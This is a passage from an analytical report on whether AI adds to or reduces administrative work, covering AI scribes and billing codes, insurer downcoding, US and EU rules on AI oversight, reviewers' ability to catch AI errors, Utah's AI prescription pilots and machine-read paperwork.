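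UCSF reports these increases as 5.8% more units from 2.8% more visits. About half of the additional revenue therefore came from seeing more patients, which is main work, not paperwork. The other half came from billing more for each visit, an increase that Holmgren and colleagues put at 0.04 units, or about $1.30 a visit. Insurers did not deny a larger share of the claims, which might mean that the codes were accurate or that insurers had not yet started to object.

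The JAMA study found a gain of $167 a month per clinician, smaller than the $254 at UCSF. A case study of one health system that uses Suki, a commercial scribe, reported $1,004 a month. Vendors have an obvious reason to publicise results like this. According to *Policy brief*, an article about scribes and coding, companies that once promoted scribes as a remedy for burnout increasingly sell them as a way to bring in revenue.

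Trilliant Health, a health analytics company, examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest codes rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new patients. This is weak evidence that the scribes caused the increase, because Trilliant had no comparison group of systems without scribes and most of the period came before scribes were common. The coding rules also changed in 2021, basing the level of a visit on the complexity of the decisions or the total time, with less weight on the patient's history and physical examination.

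### Inflated bills or overdue payments

Insurers treat the higher codes as waste. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, has published two estimates of how much AI-assisted billing added to spending: $2.3 billion over three years to early 2025 (HFMA, 2026) and $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026). The association argues that if patients had really been sicker, hospitals would have given them more treatment, but the hospitals did not.

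One of its examples is anaemia after childbirth. DHInsights reports that blood transfusion rates did not rise significantly at the hospitals where this diagnosis increased most. That looks suspicious, but a hospital that started recording mild cases it had previously ignored would produce the same figures, because most women with mild anaemia need iron tablets rather than a transfusion. DHInsights also cautions that the analysis does not establish that AI caused the higher costs.

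The American Hospital Association replies in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that hospital patients are sicker than before, partly because simple cases have moved to outpatient clinics. Its evidence includes a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill a hospital's patients are. But hospitals calculate this index from the same billing codes that insurers are questioning, so it would also rise if hospitals coded the same patients more aggressively.

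Trilliant's better defence is that doctors may have billed too little in the past because their notes were incomplete or because they feared prosecution for overcharging. Scribes would then be correcting past underbilling, and the increase should level off once the notes are complete. If doctors and software companies are inflating the codes, the increase could continue for much longer. Trilliant suggests a more direct test, in which independent reviewers use the digital records scribes leave to compare a sample of visits with the codes on the bills. The reviewers would need patients' consent and access to any recordings the hospital has kept. Nobody has published a large audit of this kind.

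Even if every new code is accurate, though, patients and employers pay more for the same care. A doctor who always adjusted the insulin but never billed for it was in effect giving the insurer a discount. With a scribe, the adjustment is billed, but the patient gets nothing new. Hospitals gain money at the expense of people who pay premiums, but this transfer does not in itself add administrative work. The added work comes from selecting, questioning and defending the codes.

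The transfer is also smaller than some headlines suggest. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy PwC that medical costs for employers' insurance will rise by 9% in 2027, with AI documentation among the largest drivers. At UCSF, scribes raised billing per visit by about 3%. Even if every doctor in the country adopted scribes in a single year, that effect could explain only part of the forecast 9% increase, because office visits are only part of medical spending. Higher coding of hospital admissions could add to the effect. BCBS attributes about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs between 2023 and 2024, or nearly two percentage points, to higher coding, whether or not AI caused it.

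### Automatic downgrading

Some insurers now use software to lower billing codes that look too high, a practice called downcoding. The software might compare a doctor's codes with those of colleagues who have similar patients, and the insurer might then pay for a level 4 visit when she billed for level 5. The hospital association complains that insurers often do this without reading the medical notes, so a doctor with unusually ill patients has to appeal to get the right payment.

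Such appeals are often not worth the money. Rediger cites an average cost of $25 to rework a denied claim. If a downgrade costs a practice $40 and an appeal succeeds half the time, the practice can expect to recover only $20, so it accepts the loss. An insurer could then downgrade thousands of visits, rightly or wrongly, with little resistance. If AI reduced the cost of an appeal to $2.50, the practice would contest any downgrade over $5.

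The contest model assumes a fixed number of disputes, but here more disputes become worth pursuing because the paperwork is easier to write. Total spending on disputes could therefore rise, although the model predicts no change. However, insurers would also have more reason to check a code before reducing it, which would help doctors who had billed correctly.

Lower payments can also hurt practices that never used AI. Suppose two practices have similar patients, and one buys an AI scribe and bills 3% more. If the insurer responds by cutting all its rates by 1.5%, the other practice loses 1.5% of its income without having changed anything. It can recover the money by buying a scribe too, but the insurer may then cut rates again. If it does, both practices end up with their original income minus the price of the software. The Peterson report warns that small, rural and independent providers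 are the least likely to have adopted these tools.

Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn downcoding policies after opposition from doctors and scrutiny by state regulators. In 2026, legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict AI-enabled downcoding. Restricting one side's software would help the other side, but it would not give either a reason to produce less paperwork.

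### Changing what insurers pay for

Participants in the Peterson workshop generally supported adjusting prices. If more complete notes raise the average bill by 3% without more care, insurers could reduce the price of each code by 3% and spend the same as before. Doctors with complicated patients would earn more and those with simple cases less, which is what the codes were meant to achieve. But a practice without a scribe would lose the full 3%. The participants also proposed aiming reductions at practices whose codes suddenly rise. This would spare other practices but penalise one that had merely started to record its work properly.

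Another proposal is to let doctors skip prior authorisation in return for a lower price. Suppose a scan costs $500, and a request costs the doctor's side $25 and the insurer $45. The doctor loses nothing by accepting $475 without a review. The insurer saves $70 per scan, from the $25 discount and the $45 review, but has to pay for scans it would have rejected. Since $70 is 14% of $500, dropping the review saves the insurer money if it would have rejected fewer than 14% of the scans. The real threshold is lower, because some doctors would order more scans if nobody checked them.

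Either reform would still leave doctors earning more for every additional service. In *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down*, Shryock (2026) reports Pearson's view that payment models, not the technology, will decide whether AI lowers costs. If a practice received a fixed sum for each patient per year, it would earn nothing extra from a higher visit code and would have a strong reason to use AI to save time. Rediger argues in a prize-winning student essay that AI could also make it easier to run contracts that reward good results, because software can find those results in doctors' notes, which staff now have to search by hand. The essay contains no original measurements, and Rediger accepts that the savings depend on who gets to keep them.

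Fixed payments have a coding problem too. If every patient brings in the same amount, a practice does better by avoiding sick patients, so payers usually add money for those with more serious diagnoses. Medicare Advantage pays insurers this way. The hospital association points out that, according to Medicare's advisers in 2025, inflated diagnoses contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these insurers. Here the insurers' coding was in question, and they had the same reason as hospitals to record every condition they could find.

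## Paperwork created by rules on the use of AI

When a hospital buys an AI scribe or a benefits office buys a drafting tool, someone has to approve the purchase, assess the risks, train the staff, check the output and keep records. These tasks belong to the fourth step of the critics' argument, in which organisations add rules to cope with AI. Whether they cancel out the time AI saves depends mostly on whether people do them once per tool or once per document.

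### A drafting tool in a benefits office

Suppose a US federal agency that pays disability benefits wants software that reads a claimant's file and drafts a decision for an officer to sign. Most of the agency's duties in using the software come from an April 2025 memorandum by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The heaviest duties apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services.

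If the software only corrects the grammar of a letter the officer has written, the agency just has to include it in a yearly public inventory. If it recommends refusing the claim, OMB presumes that it is high-impact, and the duties multiply. OMB leaves the agency to assign some of them, but a likely division is:

| Duty | Who does it | What mistake it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Test the tool before use | Benefits team and supplier | Errors common enough to turn up in a test |
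| Assess its benefits, data, costs and effects on civil rights | Benefits team | A tool unsuited to the job |
| Review that assessment | A colleague who did not help develop the tool | Gaps in the assessment |
| Sign to accept the risk | A named official | None directly |
| Train the people who use it | Managers, at intervals | Misreading of the output |
| Monitor results | Benefits team | Faults that appear later |
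| Offer a human review and an appeal | Claims officers | Wrong decisions that claimants notice |
| List the tool publicly | Chief AI officer, yearly | None directly |

The agency also needs a chief AI officer, a policy on generative AI and, if it is large, a governance board. The tool needs both a formal acceptance of the AI's risk and the separate security approval that every government computer system already needs. The agency can waive a duty, but a waiver requires a written justification, a report to OMB within 30 days, a public summary and a new certification every year.

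OMB does not say how many hours all this takes. Suppose testing and assessment take 200 hours, a year of monitoring takes 240, the inventory takes 10, and training takes two hours per officer. If the tool saves each officer 10 minutes a day over 220 working days, an office needs 13 officers to break even in the first year. An office of 300 would save 11,000 hours and spend 1,050 on compliance, while an office of six would save 220 hours and spend 462.

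Duties that apply to every document take as much time per document in a large office as in a small one. If each officer issues ten decisions a day and has to spend a minute per decision recording that she reviewed the draft, the entire time saving is lost, whether the office has six officers or 300. An agency that wants to reduce compliance work should therefore look at the one-minute form before the 200-hour assessment.

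### How US agencies met the deadline

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to carry out these duties or stop using the tools. They reported 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 a year earlier (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Only 445 were high-impact (Caputo, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026). An expert quoted by FedScoop, a government technology news site, attributed the growth to better reporting and new uses, with a particularly large jump at NASA.

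Agencies responded to the deadline differently, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed nine fields for each of its 90 high-impact tools in use, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its one high-impact tool had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review.

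Other agencies reclassified their tools. The Department of Energy relabeled two Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact, which exempted them from the duties. The new label may well be correct, since a general office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But officials also have a strong reason to prefer a label that brings one duty instead of eight, and an outsider can't tell from the inventory whether that was why the label changed. The withdrawn tools are better evidence that the rules had an effect, though their withdrawal doesn't show that they were doing harm.

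OMB has already trimmed the inventory. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) called it "impracticable" to list every use of ordinary commercial software. Agencies now certify such uses together on a form and report only the high-impact ones individually.

### The European rules and their new dates

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or a public benefit. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what organisations that use such systems must do:

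- Follow the supplier's instructions, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
- Monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it appears to present a risk.
- Keep its automatic logs for at least six months.
- Tell workers before using it on them, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.
- If they are public bodies, register their use and avoid systems that are missing from the EU database.

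Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation's wording ties that date to older systems, although Cooley, a law firm, gives 2030 as the deadline for public authorities in general. An authority that buys a new system in 2028 may therefore not have until 2030 to comply.

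According to the amendments, late technical standards had made compliance "heavier than expected". On the whole, the amendments postpone more duties than they remove, but they do lighten some. Employers must help their staff understand AI but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. An organisation that has already assessed a system's effects on data protection can reuse the relevant parts in its assessment of fundamental rights. Legislators rejected a proposal to drop the registration requirement for systems that suppliers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, such as tools for narrow procedural tasks.

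Companies still have some work to do while the rules are postponed. The law firm Cooley advises them to keep preparing, though law firms earn fees from such advice. Companies also have to work out which category their software belongs to, and the examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not cover every case.

### What compliance might cost

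The best-known estimates of the European law's cost date from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The European Commission, which had a reason to keep the number low because it was proposing the law, expected human oversight to cost the user of a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €40 an hour, that pays for 125 to 200 hours. If each draft takes 20 minutes to check, that is enough time for 375 to 600 drafts, which a large benefits office could issue in a day.

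The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It put the cost to a small firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. Most of the €400,000 is for a quality management system, which the law requires of firms that develop high-risk AI but not of firms that only use it. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the figures behind both estimates, objected that the Center for Data Innovation assumed firms had no such controls already.

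Neither estimate is much use to a hospital buying a drafting tool. The Commission's is more relevant because it concerns users, but its annual sum makes sense only for a system that produces a few decisions a day.

### What the rules protect against

The strongest reason for these duties is that the people who suffer from a faulty system usually can't see it or choose another. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income averaging to unlawfully claim about A$1.7 billion in welfare debts from more than 400,000 people. The calculation was simple and involved no modern AI, but testing it on people with irregular earnings would have revealed the fault, and preventing that harm would have justified a few hundred hours of work.

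Logs can also reduce the work of correcting errors. Suppose a drafting tool misreads one date format, causing an agency to wrongly refuse 2,000 of 100,000 claims. If the agency's logs record the dates the tool used, it can find those 2,000 files and correct them in 1,000 hours, at half an hour each. Without logs, it might have to reopen all 100,000, which would take 50,000 hours. Most logs will never be useful in this way, but they require little work because software keeps them automatically.

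Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, told FedScoop that without such safeguards some of the riskiest federal tools would have no "real oversight". Anex-Ries also pointed out that the Trump administration kept many of the practices the Biden administration had introduced, so support for them crosses party lines. Agencies had been working on these practices since March 2024, which makes it harder to blame a missed deadline on short notice.

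### What courts ask of lawyers

Lawyers in American federal courts already had a duty that covers their use of AI. When they sign a filing, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 under this existing rule for submitting a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Some judges required lawyers to file a certificate about their use of AI. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, had lawyers certify either that they had not drafted with generative AI or that a person had checked what it wrote. The appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar certificate in 2023 but dropped it the next year and reminded lawyers of their existing duties.

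A certificate may prompt a busy lawyer to check citations, but a careless lawyer can sign it without reading it, as with the statements on grant applications. Looking up 30 citations at two minutes each takes an hour and finds the invented ones. South Korean courts now have software that can find many of them faster by matching case numbers against official records. Certificates also add work when each judge wants different wording, because a lawyer with cases before five judges has to look up five sets of rules.

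### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Many of these rules rely on a person to catch the AI's errors, and experiments suggest that people often miss them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

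Training may not stop people from relying on wrong AI advice. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who received only correct advice from a language model scored 85% on diagnosis, while those who received some advice with deliberate errors scored 73%, although they were free to ignore it.

A human reviewer can also make a good system's results worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsen them when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong moments. The models in these experiments are now old.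 Better models make fewer mistakes, though rare mistakes are easier to miss.

The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 government policies on human oversight in 2022. He concluded that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them, and that the policies let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility for faulty tools onto front-line staff. Suppose an officer has four minutes for each decision and a file takes 20 minutes to read. Her signature mainly determines who will answer for a mistake, since she can't have read the whole file.

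The European law's requirement that reviewers have competence, authority and support is meant to prevent this, but an organisation can satisfy it on paper. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording when she must step in, whom she should alert and what happened when the system misbehaved. These records take longer to keep than a chart, but an auditor could use them to check whether anyone ever stopped the system.

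An agency can also directly test how well its reviewers catch errors. Airports test their screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto scans of real bags. A benefits office could slip 50 drafts with known errors into its officers' queues each month, and stop any they missed from reaching claimants. If officers caught only 20 of them, the agency would know that its sign-off was mostly a formality. At four minutes per draft, reviewing all 50 would take a little over three hours.

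### What Canada's register reveals

Canada published a register of its federal AI systems in November 2025, partly to help departments avoid duplicating each other's work. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read all 409 entries, which come from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and in many entries the organisation promises that the system will reduce workloads or backlogs.

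The entries describe the software in some detail but rarely cover how staff learn to use a system, how they check its output or what happens when it is wrong. For example, border officers use a name-matching tool that flags travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. A traveller can learn this from the entry, but not whether a match automatically leads to a search or is merely a hint.

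Das and colleagues conclude that such a register risks becoming a "performative compliance exercise". This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. However, they studied the register rather than the offices, and a department may train its staff well without mentioning it there. They also note that few entries mention a completed impact assessment, and cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published government assessment. The lack of published assessments is more serious, because Canadian policy requires departments to publish them for automated decision systems.

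The obvious remedy is to ask for more information, but that would create more paperwork. If describing training, review and known errors took ten hours per entry, the 409 entries would need about 4,100 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. Most of that time would be spent on internal search tools and translation software that nobody is likely to contest. Requiring the extra detail only for systems that affect decisions about people would still help the traveller at the border and would take a fraction of the time.

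The register may already be useful inside the government. Several departments adopted or adapted a chatbot built by the broadcasting regulator, and an official who finds such a tool in the register could save months of development. Das and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

### Oversight that shrinks in Utah

Utah is testing a way to reduce checking as evidence accumulates. It has approved two pilots in which AI handles prescriptions. One, from Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for $4 each. The other, which Nolla Health began in October 2026, issues new prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

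| Stage | New acne prescriptions | Renewals |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each one beforehand | First 100 patients | First 250 |
| A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 |
| A doctor checks a sample | Weekly | About 10%, at random |

For renewals, Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* counts the first 250 patients, while Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* counts the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The second version is much stricter, since good results with blood pressure pills are little evidence of good results with antidepressants.

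Suppose 10,000 people use the acne service. Doctors would review the first 500 patients and, through weekly samples, 5% of the rest, which is another 475. At three minutes each, that takes about 49 hours, compared with 500 hours to review everyone.

The number of early checks limits what they can establish. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when q is about 3/n. So after 100 cases without an error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%, or 60 in every 10,000 patients. That rate may be tolerable for acne creams, where a mistake usually means a rash, but not for a drug that can cause internal bleeding. The calculation also assumes that the doctor notices every error, which the experiments on reviewers give reason to doubt.

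The renewal pilot has not yet demonstrated a saving. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that after about three months, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, although Fortune (2026) had announced the pilot with the words "no doctor required". The office had heard of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers found weaknesses that a determined attacker might exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

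Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, criticises the general approach because companies set their own benchmarks and release a product before studying how well it works. The criticism of companies judging their own results is fair. In the renewal pilot, Doctronic supplied the analysis of cases in which clinicians disagreed with its software. Utah could address much of this criticism by having independent doctors choose and review the sample, which would add few hours of work because the sample is small.

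Replacing the model also removes the justification for reduced checking. Caputo proposes that an agency should have to repeat some of its procedures after a "material" change to a model, and OMB already requires reassessment after significant modifications. But if Nolla treated 400 patients a month, updated its model monthly and restarted the count each time, it would never reach 500 cases, and doctors would review every patient indefinitely. A less burdensome rule would be to run the new model on the 500 cases doctors had already reviewed. If its answers differed from the old model's in 2% of them, a doctor would have ten cases to read.

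## Documents written by one machine and read by another

Utah designed its pilots so that doctors would eventually see only a sample of the prescriptions. If offices handled the rest of their paperwork this way, with software writing the documents and other software reading them, most of the argument that AI adds to bureaucracy would fail. A hospital's software could exchange a thousand messages with an insurer's about one knee operation, using only computing power and no one's time.

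Computing power can be expensive, but even at the software company that doubled its developers' output, one AI tool cost far less than a developer's salary. The objection is therefore serious, though its strength depends on how many of the documents end up reaching a person.

### When more documents mean less human work

Suppose people used to handle every document. The number of documents then grows g-fold, and a share e of them still reaches a person. If each of those takes as long as before, human work falls only when

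g × e < 1

For example, an office that handles 100 requests a month at 9 minutes each spends 15 hours on them. If AI brings in ten times as many requests and software settles 90% of them, 100 requests still reach a person, and the staff still spend 15 hours a month on them.

The staff would probably be worse off than this, because the requests that software can't settle tend to be the difficult ones. Say that 90 of the original 100 requests took 7 minutes each and the other 10 took 27. After tenfold growth, the software settles 900 easy requests and refers 100 hard ones, which take 45 hours. If a referred document takes k times as long as the average document used to, the condition becomes

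g × e × k < 1

In this office k is 3, so after tenfold growth the staff save time only if fewer than one request in 30 reaches them.

That assumes the new requests are as difficult as the old ones. They may be easier if the people who used to find writing too much effort mostly had small questions. If all 900 additional requests are easy, only the original 10 hard ones reach the staff.

| Requests that reach a person | Number a month | Minutes each | Hours a month |
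|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, before AI | 100 | 9 | 15 |
| 10% after tenfold growth, of average difficulty | 100 | 9 | 15 |
| 10% after tenfold growth, all hard | 100 | 27 | 45 |
| 1% after tenfold growth, all hard | 10 | 27 | 4.5 |

The software company comes closest to a measured case. As the volume of code changes rose, people there reviewed a smaller share of them but still did about 2.4 times as many reviews as before. Many of these reviews were quick approvals, so the hours spent on review probably grew by less.

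Some organisations don't allow e to fall. British universities submit statements about the effects of their research to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of research quality. The London School of Economics' *Use of AI in REF preparations* lets staff draft these statements with AI, but a person must verify, edit and approve each one. With e fixed at 1, the time saved on each statement depends on how long the editing takes. If editing takes a quarter as long as writing a statement used to, staff save time until they produce four times as many.

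### What a document is for

Even if no document reached a person, the organisation might lose whatever the document was for. A yearly performance review, for instance, can make a manager think about how an employee has worked and commit her to a judgement or promise that the employee can quote back to her. It also shows everyone that the company has carried out its yearly ritual. A REF impact statement similarly makes a department ask what its research changed, commits the university to the answer, and shows the public that universities account for their money.

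Automating a document can remove the thinking that writing it required. Nora Jenkins Townson, who runs an external HR department for technology companies, told Carrier Management (2025) that numerous start-ups had offered her systems to "fix" performance reviews, for example by turning a manager's weekly rating cards into a yearly review. She thinks such systems work well only if the company has already decided what good performance means in each job. Otherwise, the software produces a review even though nobody has made that decision.

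But managers don't always think well without help. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that they forget things and give too much weight to recent months. Benjamin Levick of the card company Ramp describes a manager who has a few hours for a review and looks at 2% of what the employee produced. Dellarocas (2026), in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse*, recommends using AI to find evidence in everyday work, such as decisions an employee made or colleagues she mentored. He says most companies just use it to polish the old kind of review faster. A manager may think harder than before if AI collects the evidence and she judges it, but she may not think about the judgement at all if AI writes it.

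Commitments survive automation better, because a signature can bind people to text they have never read, as happens with most phone contracts. According to Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*, the bank treats an AI draft as a starting point and holds employees responsible for what they submit. Carrier Management reports that JPMorgan also forbids managers to use AI to assign scores or to decide pay and promotions. But nobody may act on the commitment. If software writes that an employee will be ready for promotion in June, and only the HR department's software reads it, her manager may not learn of the promise until she complains in July. A better system could search reviews for promises and remind managers before they are due.

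| Purpose of a performance review | If software writes it | If software reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Making the manager think | Mostly lost, unless software only gathers evidence | Kept, if she wrote it herself |
| Committing her to something | Kept, if she reads it before signing | Easier to track, but easy to ignore |
| Showing that the ritual took place | Kept, as long as people take it seriously | Kept, on the same condition |

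### Rituals that take no effort

In *Large language models will upend human rituals* (2024), the sociologist Marion Fourcade and the political scientist Henry Farrell examine the third purpose. They argue that organisations could not work without rituals such as reference letters, end-of-year reports and performance reviews, which show people what the rules are and that others expect to follow them. The wording is often dull by design, because it is meant to align people rather than surprise them. Language models are very good at producing the expected phrases with small variations.

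In Programmable Mutter's *There's a killer app for Large Language Models*, Farrell compares the models to prayer wheels and describes a friend whose employer required a statement on diversity. The friend spent hours writing a thoughtful one, then had ChatGPT write another for comparison. The friend submitted the first, but suspected the employer would have preferred the second. Farrell explains this with an experiment by the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked students where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. They tended to choose Grand Central Station at midday because it was the obvious answer. Farrell says ChatGPT is well suited to ritual texts because they require obvious answers of this kind, which it is good at picking.

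AI becomes a problem when a ritual also has to produce knowledge, as peer reviews and performance reviews do. People accept these judgements because they believe someone took care over them. An employee might learn from harsh criticism that her manager had struggled to write, but she would resent it if she suspected that a chatbot had produced it. Cappelli thinks praise also becomes less convincing, because an employee who knows that AI helped to write it has reason to doubt that her boss agrees with it. Fourcade and Farrell call this loss of knowledge "decoupling". In Meyer and Rowan's older use of the word, the formal procedure might never have affected the work.

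The company might then notice that nobody writes or reads the reviews and abolish them, or it might ask for them every month because they no longer seem to take any effort. Fourcade and Farrell do not predict either outcome.

Whether empty rituals survive may depend on how openly people talk about using AI. Farrell cites the game theorist Michael Chwe, who argues that public rituals work by letting each person know what the others know. By the same logic, reviews could continue even if every manager in a company suspected that the others used a chatbot to write them, as long as nobody mentioned it. If the chief executive admitted at a staff meeting that a chatbot wrote hers, the pretence would be much harder to keep up. Rules that make people disclose their use of AI could therefore help to end empty rituals, even though disclosure adds a little paperwork.

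The limited evidence from companies suggests that reviews are becoming more frequent. Human Resources Director's *Performance management shifting to frequent feedback, say HR leaders* (2026) describes the annual review turning into year-round feedback without disappearing. Sandle's *Q&A* (2026) also reports shorter, more frequent conversations as AI reduces managers' administrative work. If a yearly review took a manager three hours per employee, monthly ones save her time only if each takes less than 15 minutes. She might reasonably spend longer, though, because talking to staff about their work is a manager's main job, and only the form she fills in afterwards is overhead.

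Managers may also be less keen to automate reviews than the theory suggests. TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, in which 33% said they had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier put the figure at 41%. The two surveys may not be comparable, and some managers may have become less willing to admit using AI.

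### What British academics expected in 2023

Academics often complain about empty rituals, so universities are a good place to look for them. *Generative AI and the Automating of Academia* (Watermeyer, Phipps and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey of university staff that ran for two months from June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and social media, so the 284 academics who answered are not a representative sample. About half used generative AI for work, and 83% expected to use it more.

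Some respondents described what they did with the time they saved:

- A professor who had submitted 4 grant applications in the previous 12 months submitted 12 in the next 6, which is six times the rate.
- An academic manager paid a contractor £100 a week to do basic administration, with AI correcting the contractor's English. This freed two days a week for private consultancy.
- A senior lecturer and two colleagues had to take a teaching certificate, which required written reflections on their work. They found it easier to generate some of these than to spend hours on "a tick on a spread sheet for the University".

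The certificate's designers presumably wanted lecturers to think about their teaching, but the lecturer saw it as a ritual. The university gets the same tick either way, so it can't tell from its spreadsheet who did the thinking.

Other respondents feared that managers would expect more from them in less time. In Times Higher Education's *AI will add to ‘academic drudgery’ without ‘violent awakening’* (2023), Richard Watermeyer, who led the study, warned that universities would fill the saved time with more administration. He also thought academics might reach a breaking point and refuse the work. In *If generative AI is saving academics time* (2024), Watermeyer, Lanclos and Phipps found little evidence that academics used the time to think. They suggested that universities use AI's arrival to ask which tasks were already redundant.

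This evidence is early and consists of opinions. The survey didn't measure how many hours anyone spent on administration, so the warning is a forecast by people who were already unhappy with their workload. The professor's account of grant applications is a clear example of rebound, but it comes from one person. The models of 2023 were also much weaker than today's and could not have handled a whole procedure.

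### Machines at both ends of a research assessment

Watermeyer later led a study of AI in the REF. University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* describes the use of AI at 16 universities. Some were already using it to gather evidence of their research's impact and help write it up. Others used it to review and score their own research before submission.

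The potential saving is large, since the 2021 exercise cost about £471 million, an average of £3 million per university. But the results influence how the government distributes about £2 billion a year, so each university has a reason to spend the time it saves on making its submission more persuasive, as hospitals and insurers do in their disputes. The study also recommends a published AI policy at every university, staff training and a national governance framework, all of which would add work. Watermeyer accepts that AI could relieve some of the burden while creating "new bureaucratic challenges of its own".

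In the study's survey of almost 400 academics and professional staff, 86% disagreed with assessment panels using AI to help judge impact statements, according to Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029*. Respondents were least opposed to universities using AI to develop the statements, which 23% supported. If the REF followed these preferences, people would still read every statement, even those that took little effort to write.

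Governments can abolish such exercises. Australia and New Zealand have both recently discontinued comparable assessments, although there is no sign that AI was the reason.

### Finding what an organisation already knows

Farrell makes a better case for machine readers in his later work. Surveilled's *AI and the Management Singularity* (2025), a newsletter, summarises an essay in which he lists four uses for language models in large organisations, only one of which is about ritual: doing small tedious tasks, summarising large bodies of information, writing ritual text and translating between departments. Farrell expects any transformation to be boring, like the changes brought about by the filing cabinet and the spreadsheet, because big organisations struggle most with collecting what they know and coordinating what they do.

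Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi develop this idea in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They imagine papers in a Nebraska field office that would be valuable if combined with statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington. Nobody is likely to make the connection now, but a language model that could read all three might. They also describe how the branches of the US military use different terms, which can cause serious failures when they work together. The Department of Defense runs a programme to standardise its vocabulary. A model could translate between the branches instead, and Farrell and Shalizi think the benefits would probably far outweigh the drawbacks.

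Software that reads reports could make some unread paperwork useful. Suppose technicians at 200 sites file monthly reports that head office has no time to open. Software that reads them all might find that three sites have the same faulty valve. More reports help in this case, as long as the technicians write down what they saw. But if software compiles the reports from data that head office already holds, head office could search that data directly. The reports would serve no purpose unless someone needed them to hold a technician accountable.

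Farrell and Shalizi expect machine readers to have blind spots of their own. Statistical models do well on common cases partly by doing worse on rare ones, so a summary of 10,000 public comments may capture the main complaints and leave out the one person who noticed a new problem. Two branches sometimes use different words because they work differently, and a smooth translation would hide that. People will also write with the machine in mind. Chinese provincial officials whose careers depended on economic growth found ways to manipulate the statistics, and officials could also shape the documents a model reads about them. Head office would then need people to check the originals, which would raise e again.

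The number of summaries matters too. If a warning about the valve passes through four levels of management, and each level's summary keeps it nine times out of ten, it reaches the board only 66% of the time. Automating all four summaries at the same accuracy would save the managers time but lose just as many warnings. A single automated summary of the technicians' own reports would get the warning to the board 90% of the time, and the company could stop asking the levels in between for reports.

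## Where AI has removed administrative work, and what working hours show

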